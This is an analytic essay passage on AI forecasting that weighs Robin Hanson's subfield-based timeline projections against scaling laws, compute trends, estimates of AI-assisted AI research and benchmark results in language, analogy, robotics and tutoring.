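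Citations might depend on the rank of an advance within its field and not on its size. If researchers cite the most useful paper most often, the next most useful a bit less, and so on, two fields with a hundred papers each will have the same citation distribution, even if the best paper improves performance by 2 percent in one and doubles it in the other. Hanson considered this possibility and thought it would be surprising, but it is hard to rule out using citations alone.

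Many small advances can also produce a large jump in ability. The first nuclear bomb depended on a long series of improvements in physics, metallurgy and explosives. None caused a nuclear explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from nothing to more than 20 kilotons. A citation count would have shown gradual research up to the test.

Hanson has proposed checking whether citations in machine learning are unusually concentrated in a few papers. That would still be some evidence against his view, but we would learn little from the usual pattern about how far the next discovery could raise ability.

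### Are tools and brains better evidence?

The argument about tools compares tools that people already use, which may hide the value of the most general ones. If two accountants differ mainly in how well they know the tax rules, comparing their incomes would suggest that specific knowledge is the most valuable. But both can read, and one who lost that ability would get little use from her knowledge of tax law. General tools often look unimportant because everyone has them, but a machine that gained a new general ability would benefit in many tasks at once.

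Hanson himself also sees some very large lumps in history. In the debate he names three events (whatever first made humans special, then farming, then industry) after which the economy grew at least a hundred times faster. These are rare, as he says, but there is a lot of time for another one in a projection of several centuries.

The evidence on brains mostly supports his description. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (2008) attributes human intelligence to subtle refinements in brain architecture rather than large-scale alterations. According to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues questioned the popular idea that humans have a disproportionately large frontal cortex, because the evidence came from small studies, many of which left out apes. The difference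 in brain size is harder to call modest, though. Relative to body size, a chimpanzee's brain is only a bit more than a third as large as a human's, according to figures in a Macmillan textbook.

However, both men can use a modest change in the brain as evidence. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in architecture can have enormous effects, while Hanson says the change only allowed people to start accumulating culture, which then took a very long time. Hanson also warned in the interview that small parts of a brain can matter a lot, just as a long program needs many lines of code it rarely runs. The two species' brains could therefore be similar overall and still have a small but decisive difference.

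Hanson's explanation probably fits human history better, since people had modern brains long before they had physics or writing. But it is less reassuring about AI, because humans needed thousands of generations to build their culture, while a machine that could learn from the written record would start with much of it.

### A theory, a method and a system

People arguing about "general intelligence" often fail to distinguish a theory from a method or a finished system. A mathematical theory of intelligence describes what an ideal mind would do. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, defines an agent's best action by weighing every computable explanation of what it has observed. No computer can do the full calculation, so the theory has not made robots better at grasping. *Irreducible Detail* accepts that general theories can clarify what intelligence means, but Hanson doubts that there are theories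 powerful enough to transform AI.

A general-purpose method is a technique that improves many subfields, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before physicists developed thermodynamics. Someone forecasting the output of mines in 1750 would have needed to know about the engines but not the theory.

A broadly capable system may perform its many tasks with separate parts. A phone takes pictures and gives directions, but a better camera doesn't improve its maps. If engineers built a human-level machine from a thousand unrelated programs, progress on each program could remain independent of progress on the others until they finished the machine. Conversely, researchers could use one method to build separate programs for speech and vision, and any improvement in the method would help both.

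The general-purpose method is the important case for Hanson's projection. Even if he is right to be sceptical of a "great grand theory", the projection could fail because many subfields had adopted the same method. Such a method could improve a little every month and cause no visible jump, but if it sped up progress in most subfields, all the old estimates would be too long. Evidence that innovation is gradual is evidence against large jumps, but it doesn't show whether one method can speed up many subfields.

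### Deep learning as a test case

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, is the best test so far. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected much from it in 2008. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", because he wanted to understand intelligence before building it. Hanson said it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

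In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but in each area more general methods of search and learning eventually did better as computers became cheaper. Sutton agrees with Hanson that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and concludes that researchers should therefore build methods that can find those contents instead of putting them in by hand.

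Sutton's argument is a serious challenge to the many-tools view because, even if there are a hundred thousand details to learn, people don't have to discover each of them if a machine can. His examples are favourable ones, though. Chess and Go have exact rules and are easy to simulate, and speech and vision have plenty of recordings and pictures to learn from. A robot learning to care for a patient has neither an exact simulation nor plentiful data.

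The first papers on scaling laws described the pattern more precisely. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four areas, error followed a power law, falling as they added data. The curves were steeper in some areas than in others, and no theory explained the slopes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that language models improved smoothly with more parameters, data and computation, while details such as the network's depth and width mattered little.

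These results support Hanson on some points, because progress was smooth and many design details made little difference. But they count against projecting each subfield independently, because the same method produced the progress in four subfields that Hanson would have asked about separately.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written after the release of the language model GPT-4, compares the debate with later events and gives Hanson a slight overall advantage. He had expected AI projects to converge on common designs and share improvements, while Yudkowsky expected their designs to remain too different for that. By 2023 most leading systems used the transformer, a type of neural network, and a better transformer would help with speech, language and images. Hanson had also emphasized computing power more, while Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly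 from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

Hanson's correct prediction of shared designs counts against his subfield projection. He made the prediction to argue that no single project would leave the others behind, and he seems to have been right about that. But if improvements spread easily between projects, they can also spread between subfields that use the same design.

Hanson did worse on Cyc, a project that has employed people since the 1980s to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand. He admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot was as important as its founder thought. Today's leading models don't need Cyc because they learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

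According to the retrospective, the importance of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned, without studying human games, to play Go far better than any person, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his side. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed that narrow tools could advance quickly without human knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did start from human games, and GPT-4 needed a large part of everything people have written.

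In the debate, Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Training on text does roughly this for law, chemistry and cooking at the same time. Hanson was probably right that content matters more than a clever design, but he doesn't seem to have expected that one procedure could absorb so much of it. Because one procedure can, his point about content is much weaker support for projecting each subfield separately.

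Some readers of the retrospective scored the debate differently. One gave Yudkowsky the obvious advantage for expecting very general architectures, and Hanson the obvious advantage on computing power and investment. Others objected that developers still retrain most models and can't simply transfer knowledge from one language model to another. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI systems share knowledge easily, but subfields can lose their independence even without such transfer, because developers only need to reuse the method.

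### How much of the work remains specific to each subfield?

Hanson could answer that one method still needs different data, training environments and engineering in each domain. A network that learns from text can't learn to tie shoelaces until someone collects many examples of hands tying them or builds a simulator where a robot can practise. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, which shows that sharing a method doesn't make all abilities advance together. Even for text, developers have to choose the mix of training data carefully. The retrospective mentions uncertainty about whether 5 or 15 percent of it should be computer code, and notes that Google's paper on its model PaLM 2 credits more people for data than for architecture.

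The strength of this reply depends on how much of the remaining work is specific to each subfield. Suppose a subfield has 380 years of work left at the old pace, and a general-purpose method makes some share of that work ten times faster:

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| 10% | 346 |
| 50% | 209 |
| 90% | 72 |
| 100% | 38 |

If half of the work is specific to the subfield, a general-purpose method that finished the other half instantly would still leave a wait of at least 190 years. Such a method would therefore greatly shorten the projection only if it also did most of the specific work, or if that work turned out to be easier than researchers thought.

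Experiments on transfer, in which training in one domain improves performance in another, give some idea of the size of the specific part. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than twenty language models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other domains. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that spread well to other domains, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things.

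How much a model gains from training in other domains also depends on the type of domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, applied reinforcement learning in six domains. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, when they were trained in other domains. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer in that text, they needed training in those domains.

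This fits Hanson's reply quite well. Transfer seems to work best where a model has already absorbed a lot of relevant content, and it can't replace missing content. But both studies tested written tasks, where transfer is probably easiest, so they don't show how much a model's skill in mathematics would help it control a robot hand.

Even if Hanson's reply is correct, it doesn't make the old fractions a reliable guide to future progress. A roboticist who said in 2014 that grasping had come less than 1 percent of the way was describing twenty years in which people mostly designed methods themselves. If the remaining work is to collect demonstrations and build simulators for a method that already exists, it could go faster or slower than before, and the earlier percentage is little help in predicting which. Subfields might again advance separately, each limited by its own data, but researchers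 would need to make new estimates of their progress.

### Would Hanson count deep learning as a large lump?

In 2019 Hanson said that innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would change his mind. He suggested measuring how much architecture matters. A 10 percent difference would be useful but wouldn't much affect when human-level AI arrives, while a factor of 10 or 100 would.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made a measurement of roughly this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They asked why AI developers needed so much less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. They estimated a total gain of several thousandfold and attributed most of it to the transformer replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM. Many separate improvements together explained less than a hundredfold gain. By Hanson's standard, the transformer looks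 like a large lump, although the figure relies on extrapolating from small experiments. The transformer's advantage also grows with the amount of computation, so its effect on ability arrived gradually over several years.

Hanson does not seem to have said publicly whether he regards large language models as such a lump. In 2023 he still thought that very lumpy advances and technologies that improve abilities broadly were rare. On the podcast Cognitive Revolution he compared language models with human brains and old software systems, and the topics included reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. He later guessed that emulations are only slightly more likely than AI based on language models to reach human level first. That guess is hard to reconcile with two to four more centuries of slow progress in separate subfields, unless he also expects emulations to take much longer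 than he once did.

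## Will the future pace resemble the past pace?

A projection in calendar years assumes that the inputs to research will keep changing as they did in the past. Between 1992 and 2012, AI researchers gained computing power, colleagues, data and usually money. Keeping up the same pace therefore means giving researchers more every year. A book chapter from the OECD cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind those doublings grew nearly twentyfold. With a fixed research staff, chipmakers would presumably have taken longer to achieve each doubling.

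### Counting doublings of the economy

Hanson accounts for changing inputs by counting doublings of the economy instead of years. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years, so three centuries, the middle of his range, contain twenty doublings. If AI keeps the same pace relative to other kinds of innovation, it would reach human level after twenty doublings, however long they take. An economy of brain emulations might double every month, in which case twenty doublings would take twenty months.

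Some readers told Hanson that emulations would speed up AI research in particular. In their example, a company runs a million emulations of top AI researchers, each a hundred times as productive as an average researcher and running a million times as fast as a person. If a thousand average researchers work on AI today, research would go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

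Hanson replies that an emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. The team would be equivalent to a trillion people, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. Companies could also use such teams in most other areas of innovation, so AI would gain little relative to those areas.

Hanson also expects diminishing returns from adding researchers. He says that measured rates of progress look more like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Most useful innovation happens outside formal research anyway, and countries that spend more on research don't grow noticeably faster. But diminishing returns alone wouldn't defeat the example, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, which would still cut three centuries to about eight hours.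 His objection therefore depends mainly on his argument about cost.

Hanson sees reasons for AI to slow down relative to the economy. He expects computer hardware, which has driven part of AI's progress, to improve more slowly than before. An emulation economy would also grow partly by making more emulations, which involves no innovation. If half of its growth came that way, AI would need twice as many economic doublings to reach human level.

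McCluskey accepts much of this in *AGI Timelines* but has trouble believing that AI progress would slow, even if hardware progress did. Emulations could be more intelligent than today's researchers. He cites economist Garett Jones's estimate that 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by 50 percent. AI research probably depends on intelligence more than truck driving does, so McCluskey finds it fairly plausible that smarter emulations would more than double the pace. He also thinks Hanson's claim that better hardware enabled past gains in algorithms is less than 50 percent likely to be true, since some other factor could have caused both.

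McCluskey partly defends Hanson on diminishing returns. Alexander had complained that Hanson relied on a paper about agricultural research, but Hanson also cited a study of total research spending in thirty countries. McCluskey thinks the evidence is probably consistent with less than proportionate gains from extra spending, but doubts that it helps much in judging the bolder prediction that AI progress will slow down.

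Improvement in AI hardware has not slowed much so far. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI (updated 5 November 2026), the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Company spending on these chips has changed far more, and this doubling time doesn't measure it.

### Counting doublings of computing power

Hanson's method also works with an input closer to AI research, such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Using data on 123 milestone systems, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every 6 months afterwards. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

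Suppose a subfield covered 5 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, while training compute doubled every 20 months. That makes 12 doublings for 5 percent. The remaining 95 percent is 19 times as far, so at the same progress per doubling it needs 228 more. Fivefold growth a year is about 2.3 doublings, which gives 98 years:

| Unit of progress | Used for the first 5% | Needed for the rest | Time at the recent rate |
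|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 20 | 380 | 380 years |
| Doublings of the world economy | 1.3 | 25 | 380 years |
| Doublings of training compute | 12 | 228 | 98 years |

The 98-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The early trend rests on only 19 systems, and its doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 17 months, which gives 116 years, to 29 months, which gives 68. Many subfields, such as constraint satisfaction, also made progress without training large models. If half of a subfield's progress came from inputs whose growth has not sped up since, the estimate rises from 98 years to about 156.

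The estimate also depends on when the expert answered. Legault told Hanson in 2016 that robotics had come 5 percent of the way in twenty years. By then the faster growth had lasted about six years, so training compute had doubled about 20 times over the twenty years. If the remaining 95 percent takes 19 times as many doublings, and the faster growth continues, the wait is 167 years. An expert who reports the same 5 percent after more doublings should expect less progress from each further doubling.

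Including better algorithms changes the estimate little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of recent algorithmic progress across the whole of training that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Threefold progress means that developers need a third as much computation each year for the same result. Hanson cites a 2013 study in which algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware. If that was true in the subfield, its 5 percent progress took 24 doublings of hardware and algorithms combined, and the remaining 95 percent would take 456 more. At recent rates, those doublings would take 81 to 117 years.

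Faster growth in computing power therefore isn't enough to turn centuries into a couple of decades. The growth rate rose from 0.6 doublings a year to 2.3, which shortens the projection by the same factor of about four. The 228 doublings would also be impossible to carry out, because they would multiply training compute by about 4 × 10^68, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Anyone who expects human-level AI within decades has to believe either that the original 5 percent was too low or that equal doublings don't bring equal progress.

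Twenty years of fivefold annual growth amount to about 46 doublings. For a subfield to reach human level in that time, its first 12 doublings must have covered about 20 percent of the distance, four times the fraction the researcher reported.

A different scale can have the same effect. If every 12 doublings bring twice as much progress as the previous 12, the changing-pace formula gives 41 more doublings, or about 18 years. At the other extreme, if progress is proportional to the raw amount of computation, human level would need only twenty times as much as the subfield had already used, and fivefold annual growth would supply that in under two years. A subfield at 5 percent in 2012 would have finished by about 2014, so this scale is clearly too optimistic for most of Hanson's respondents. The same answer of 5 percent can mean 98, 18 or 2 years, depending on how ability depends on computing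 power.

### How long can computing power grow this fast?

Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The cost of training the largest models rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run cost one billion dollars today, a run ten years from now would cost more than the world currently produces in a year.

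Companies have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs for leading language models grew about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense. If the current trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, but chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

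The table shows how long the 228 doublings would take if growth in training compute fell:

| What happens | Growth per year | Years for 228 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 5× | 98 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 124 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 172 |
| Spending stops growing and only chips improve | 1.49× | 396 |

The estimate in the last row is close to the original 380 years, though slightly longer, because without rising budgets training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. Chips now improve at about the pace at which training compute grew before 2010.

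Electricity and construction also limit growth. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Many Americans also don't want one nearby. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 data-centre projects that companies cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

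### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which they could hardly do in the years Hanson's respondents described. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell these systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers went from writing code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about these claims, Anthropic says its model Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before early 2025. Anthropic also reports that each engineer merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In another Anthropic document, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive.

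OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. Use of the agents has grown very fast, but these figures don't measure how much researchers discover with them.

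In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) finds Anthropic's evidence impressive but inconclusive. Coding is only one part of AI research, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also reported that when its staff thought they had chosen a research direction badly, its model Mythos suggested a better one 64 percent of the time. When they thought they had chosen well, it did so 20 percent of the time. AI systems judged which directions were better.

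Wiblin adds that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. This is roughly what Hanson would expect from adding researchers. It could also mean that the problems became harder as the team grew, and that a team of the original size would have slowed down.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested agents on a narrower task, speeding up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reports that volunteers had made this training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each one-percent gain took a person about 16 hours. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they contributed only a little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging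 apples, so people still have to climb for the rest.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

If AI speeds up AI research, better models help to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if developers stop adding people and computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

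return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI ability × gain in AI ability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Making algorithms e (about 2.7) times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. Each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

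To compare this with experience, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16-point difference between a Claude model from February 2025 and one from 2026. That gives about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56, well below 1.

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so even a real fourfold gain in engineering would increase total research effort less than fourfold. Even a company with a million automated researchers would have to ration computing power among them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

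But the safety margin is smaller than it looks. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, each added about 15 percent, right at the threshold. The margin depends just as much on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If that progress is tenfold a year, a figure from their own list, instead of threefold, then with the same growth in research effort the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the reported 9 percent exceeds it.

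Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say much the same in a July 2026 note for METR. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is better read as a guide to which measurements matter than as evidence that no acceleration is coming.

Feedback below the threshold can still raise progress to a much higher steady pace, though it wouldn't make progress speed up forever. If the product stays at 0.56 in their model and training compute is fixed, each percentage point of growth in people and experiments eventually produces 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as much algorithmic progress as it would without the feedback.

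Progress might resemble its past pace only in some subfields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that other work requires. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and software.

### When is a past rate still usable?

Some changes only rescale a past rate. If a subfield makes the same progress with every doubling of an input, and the input starts to double twice as often, the wait halves. A slowdown in chip supply lengthens the wait in the same way. A faster world economy also rescales the forecast, provided that AI keeps its place relative to other innovation, and so does a feedback loop that stays below the threshold. In each case, the forecaster can still use the old fraction but also needs the factor by which the pace changes.

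Above the threshold, no single number can convert the past pace into the future pace, because the pace keeps changing as AI advances. A past rate also becomes unusable when researchers replace the method that produced it, because adjusting for a different growth rate in computing power can't correct for that change. If a speedup affects mathematics but not robotic grasping, each subfield needs its own correction.

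Researchers could check whether rescaling the old rate of progress is enough in their own areas by comparing two periods with equal growth in training compute. Twelve doublings took about twenty years before 2010, but only about five for the largest language models since 2020. If those five years brought clearly more progress towards human level than the earlier twenty, rescaling the old rate would still overestimate the time to human-level AI.

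## How have the subfield estimates held up?

Hanson estimated in 2012 that a subfield covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level every twenty years. At that rate, it should have covered another 3.5 to 7 percent by 2026. Most of the subfields that can be checked have moved much further than that. It is less clear why the projections were wrong.

Nobody has since found a unit for measuring the distance to human level, so nobody can show that a subfield has covered 8 percent of it rather than 12. But people can still check the estimates roughly by comparing two past periods, which doesn't require knowing where human level lies. At a constant pace, the fourteen years after an estimate should have produced roughly 70 percent as much progress as the twenty years before it. The projections also imply that nearly all of the distance remains, which is hard to believe of an area where machines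 already match people on many of the original problems.

The table projects each answer to October 2026, assuming a constant pace of progress. It leaves out constraint satisfaction, which two researchers thought was already past human level, and Margaret Boden's answer, which was not about a particular subfield.

| Subfield | Fraction covered in 20 years, and year of answer | Projected total by late 2026 | Verdict |
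|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language (Cardie) | 20%, 2013 | 33% | Too slow |
| Language (Kautz) | 10%, 2016 | 15% | Far too slow |
| Analogical reasoning | 5%, 2012 | 8.5% | Far too slow |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1%, 2014 | Under 2% | Too slow |
| Robotics | 5%, 2016 | 8% | Probably too slow |
| Computer-assisted training | Under 1%, 2013 | Under 2% | Far too slow |
| Explanations that humans can understand | Under 0.5%, 2017 | Under 1% | Depends on the meaning |
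| Knowledge representation | 10%, 2012 | 17% | Depends on the meaning |
| Constraint reasoning | 10%, 2015 | 16% | Unclear |
| Big data analysis | 5%, 2015 | 8% | Cannot be scored |
| Early vision in humans | 5%, 2014 | 8% | Cannot be scored |
| Probability-related AI | 5–10%, 2012 | 8.5–17% | Unclear |

### An early check

In a comment on Jotto999's LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went through some of the oldest answers. He thought Hanson's method was making terrible predictions and that it was crazy to rely on it so heavily. He thought language and analogical reasoning had clearly progressed faster than projected, and he suspected the same of computer-assisted training. He found progress in grasping hard to measure, but thought it would be very hard to argue that it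 had advanced less than 10 percent in ten years. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what the answer meant.

Christiano also expected that researchers would give much higher percentages if asked the same question again. The AI Impacts surveys offer some support for this. The median projection from 2016 corresponds to an answer of about 13 percent in six years, and the one from 2023 to about 21 percent in five. But the surveys covered different people working in different areas, and nobody seems to have asked Hanson's respondents again.

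Christiano's check was quick and partly outside his speciality. In the same discussion, another commenter, Zack M. Davis, warned against treating this kind of judgement as a forecasting record. He was discussing the older debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and argued that people can easily convince themselves afterwards that events were less surprising under their own view. The subfield answers are less open to this than most of that debate because they came with numbers, but someone still has to decide what counts as progress.

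### Language

Claire Cardie's answer of 20 percent was the most optimistic for any unfinished subfield. Peter Norvig agreed with her in 2014 but said deeper question answering still had far to go. Deeper question answering has changed the most since then.

Researchers released SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, in 2019 because models had nearly caught up with people on its predecessor. Models passed the human baseline on the new tests within two years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was which. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, and much less often without those instructions. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in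 the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

None of these tests covers the whole field. Five minutes of small talk requires little understanding, and a model can do well on short passages while inventing facts in a long report. Translation is worse for languages with few written texts. Yet Cardie's answer implies two thirds of the distance to human level remains, and Henry Kautz's answer implies 85 percent remains. Someone who thought these gaps made up half of the field would still put language 50 percent of the way to human level, well above both projections.

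Comparing the two periods gives the same result. Between 1993 and 2013, speech recognition and machine translation went from unusable to usable. The projection implies about 65 percent as much progress over the following thirteen years. In those years, programs went from answering narrow factual questions to discussing a contract, drafting a reply to it and translating both.

### Analogical reasoning

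Melanie Mitchell's answer of 5 percent is especially useful because her area has its own standard puzzles. As a student of Douglas Hofstadter, she developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl. The puzzles look trivial, but the harder ones require solvers to notice what kind of change was made and apply it to a string where it doesn't quite fit.

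Christiano gave ten of these puzzles to the OpenAI model available at the time, and it got nine right. In the tenth, "a" had changed to "ab" and the model had to change "z". It answered "zb", but he presumed the intended answer was "zy".

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with university students on letter strings, number patterns modelled on Raven's matrices, word analogies and stories with similar plots. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most of these tasks. It was weaker at matching stories by their underlying causes, and it did badly when it had to use an analogy to solve a physical problem.

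Lewis and Mitchell objected that GPT-3 might have seen many similar puzzles in its training data. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they changed the order of the alphabet, so that the letter after c might be m, and replaced letters with unfamiliar symbols. People did about as well as before, while three GPT models did clearly worse. This suggests that the models had partly learned the usual alphabetical order rather than the general idea of a successor.

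Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting positions in a list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When the researchers let a version of GPT-4 write and run small programs to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. So the model could find the rule but had trouble carrying it out. Both sides may be right about the systems they tested, but those systems are now several generations old.

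Later tests are harder to pass by recalling similar examples. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. When the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, leading models scored below 5 percent, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. By December an OpenAI model had passed 50 percent.

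ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the aim as well as the rules. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, but that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent that September with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. The model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

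Even a model that scores well may solve the puzzles differently from people. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Mitchell and her colleagues also asked models to state the rule they had used. Some models were as accurate as people when given the grids as text, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did.

Analogy in Mitchell's sense also goes far beyond grids and letters. It includes recognising that a dispute between two neighbours resembles one between two countries, which none of these tests measures well. But a total of 8.5 percent by 2026 would mean machines had reached human level in only about a twelfth of the field. Letter strings and grid puzzles were among the field's central problems, and it is hard to justify giving them so little weight now just because machines have become good at them.

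### Robots

The physical subfields are closer to the projections. At a constant pace, Aaron Dollar's answer would put robotic grasping less than 2 percent of the way to human level now. He had noticed acceleration, but even if the pace had doubled every ten years, the total would be below 3 percent.

*AnyGrasp* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm with a simple gripper that emptied bins containing more than 300 kinds of object it had never handled. Its grasps succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, about as often as people's do under controlled conditions, and it made more than 900 picks an hour. If lifting unfamiliar objects out of a bin is just one twentieth of grasping, matching people at that alone would put the subfield 5 percent of the way to human level.

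Using an object is much harder than lifting it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of a cube while holding it. An ordinary program worked out which turns to make, and the hand only had to carry them out. It succeeded in about 60 percent of attempts with moderately scrambled cubes and 20 percent with the hardest ones. The hand often dropped the cube, which most people wouldn't do, even if they needed help to solve it.

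Jeff Legault estimated 5 percent for robotics as a whole in 2016, which projects to about 8 percent now. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, which robots of 2016 could not do. But in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, where competitors trained simulated robots to do fifty household tasks, the winning entry scored only 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Given that score, Christiano's guess that grasping was roughly at human level in simulation also looks too generous for longer tasks.

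A total of 8 percent for robotics therefore isn't absurd. Someone who considers what a nurse, a plumber and a cook do may well believe that robots still have more than nine tenths of the way to go. The projection looks weaker when the two periods are compared. It implies only about half as much progress since 2016 as in the twenty years before, and robots that follow spoken instructions in unfamiliar homes seem like a bigger advance than that.

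### Tutoring and explanation

Wendy Hall's answer is the easiest to compare with older evidence, and it already looked doubtful when she gave it in 2013. She said computer tutors had come less than 1 percent of the way to human level. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments with tutoring programs that check each step of a student's work. He found that the programs raised test results by 0.76 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, while human tutors raised them by 0.79. That would put computer tutors close to human level in what they were designed to teach.

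She may have meant something broader. Those programs covered subjects such as algebra and physics, where developers could write down the correct steps in advance, and they couldn't hold a conversation or notice that a student had stopped caring. Language models have removed much of the first limitation.

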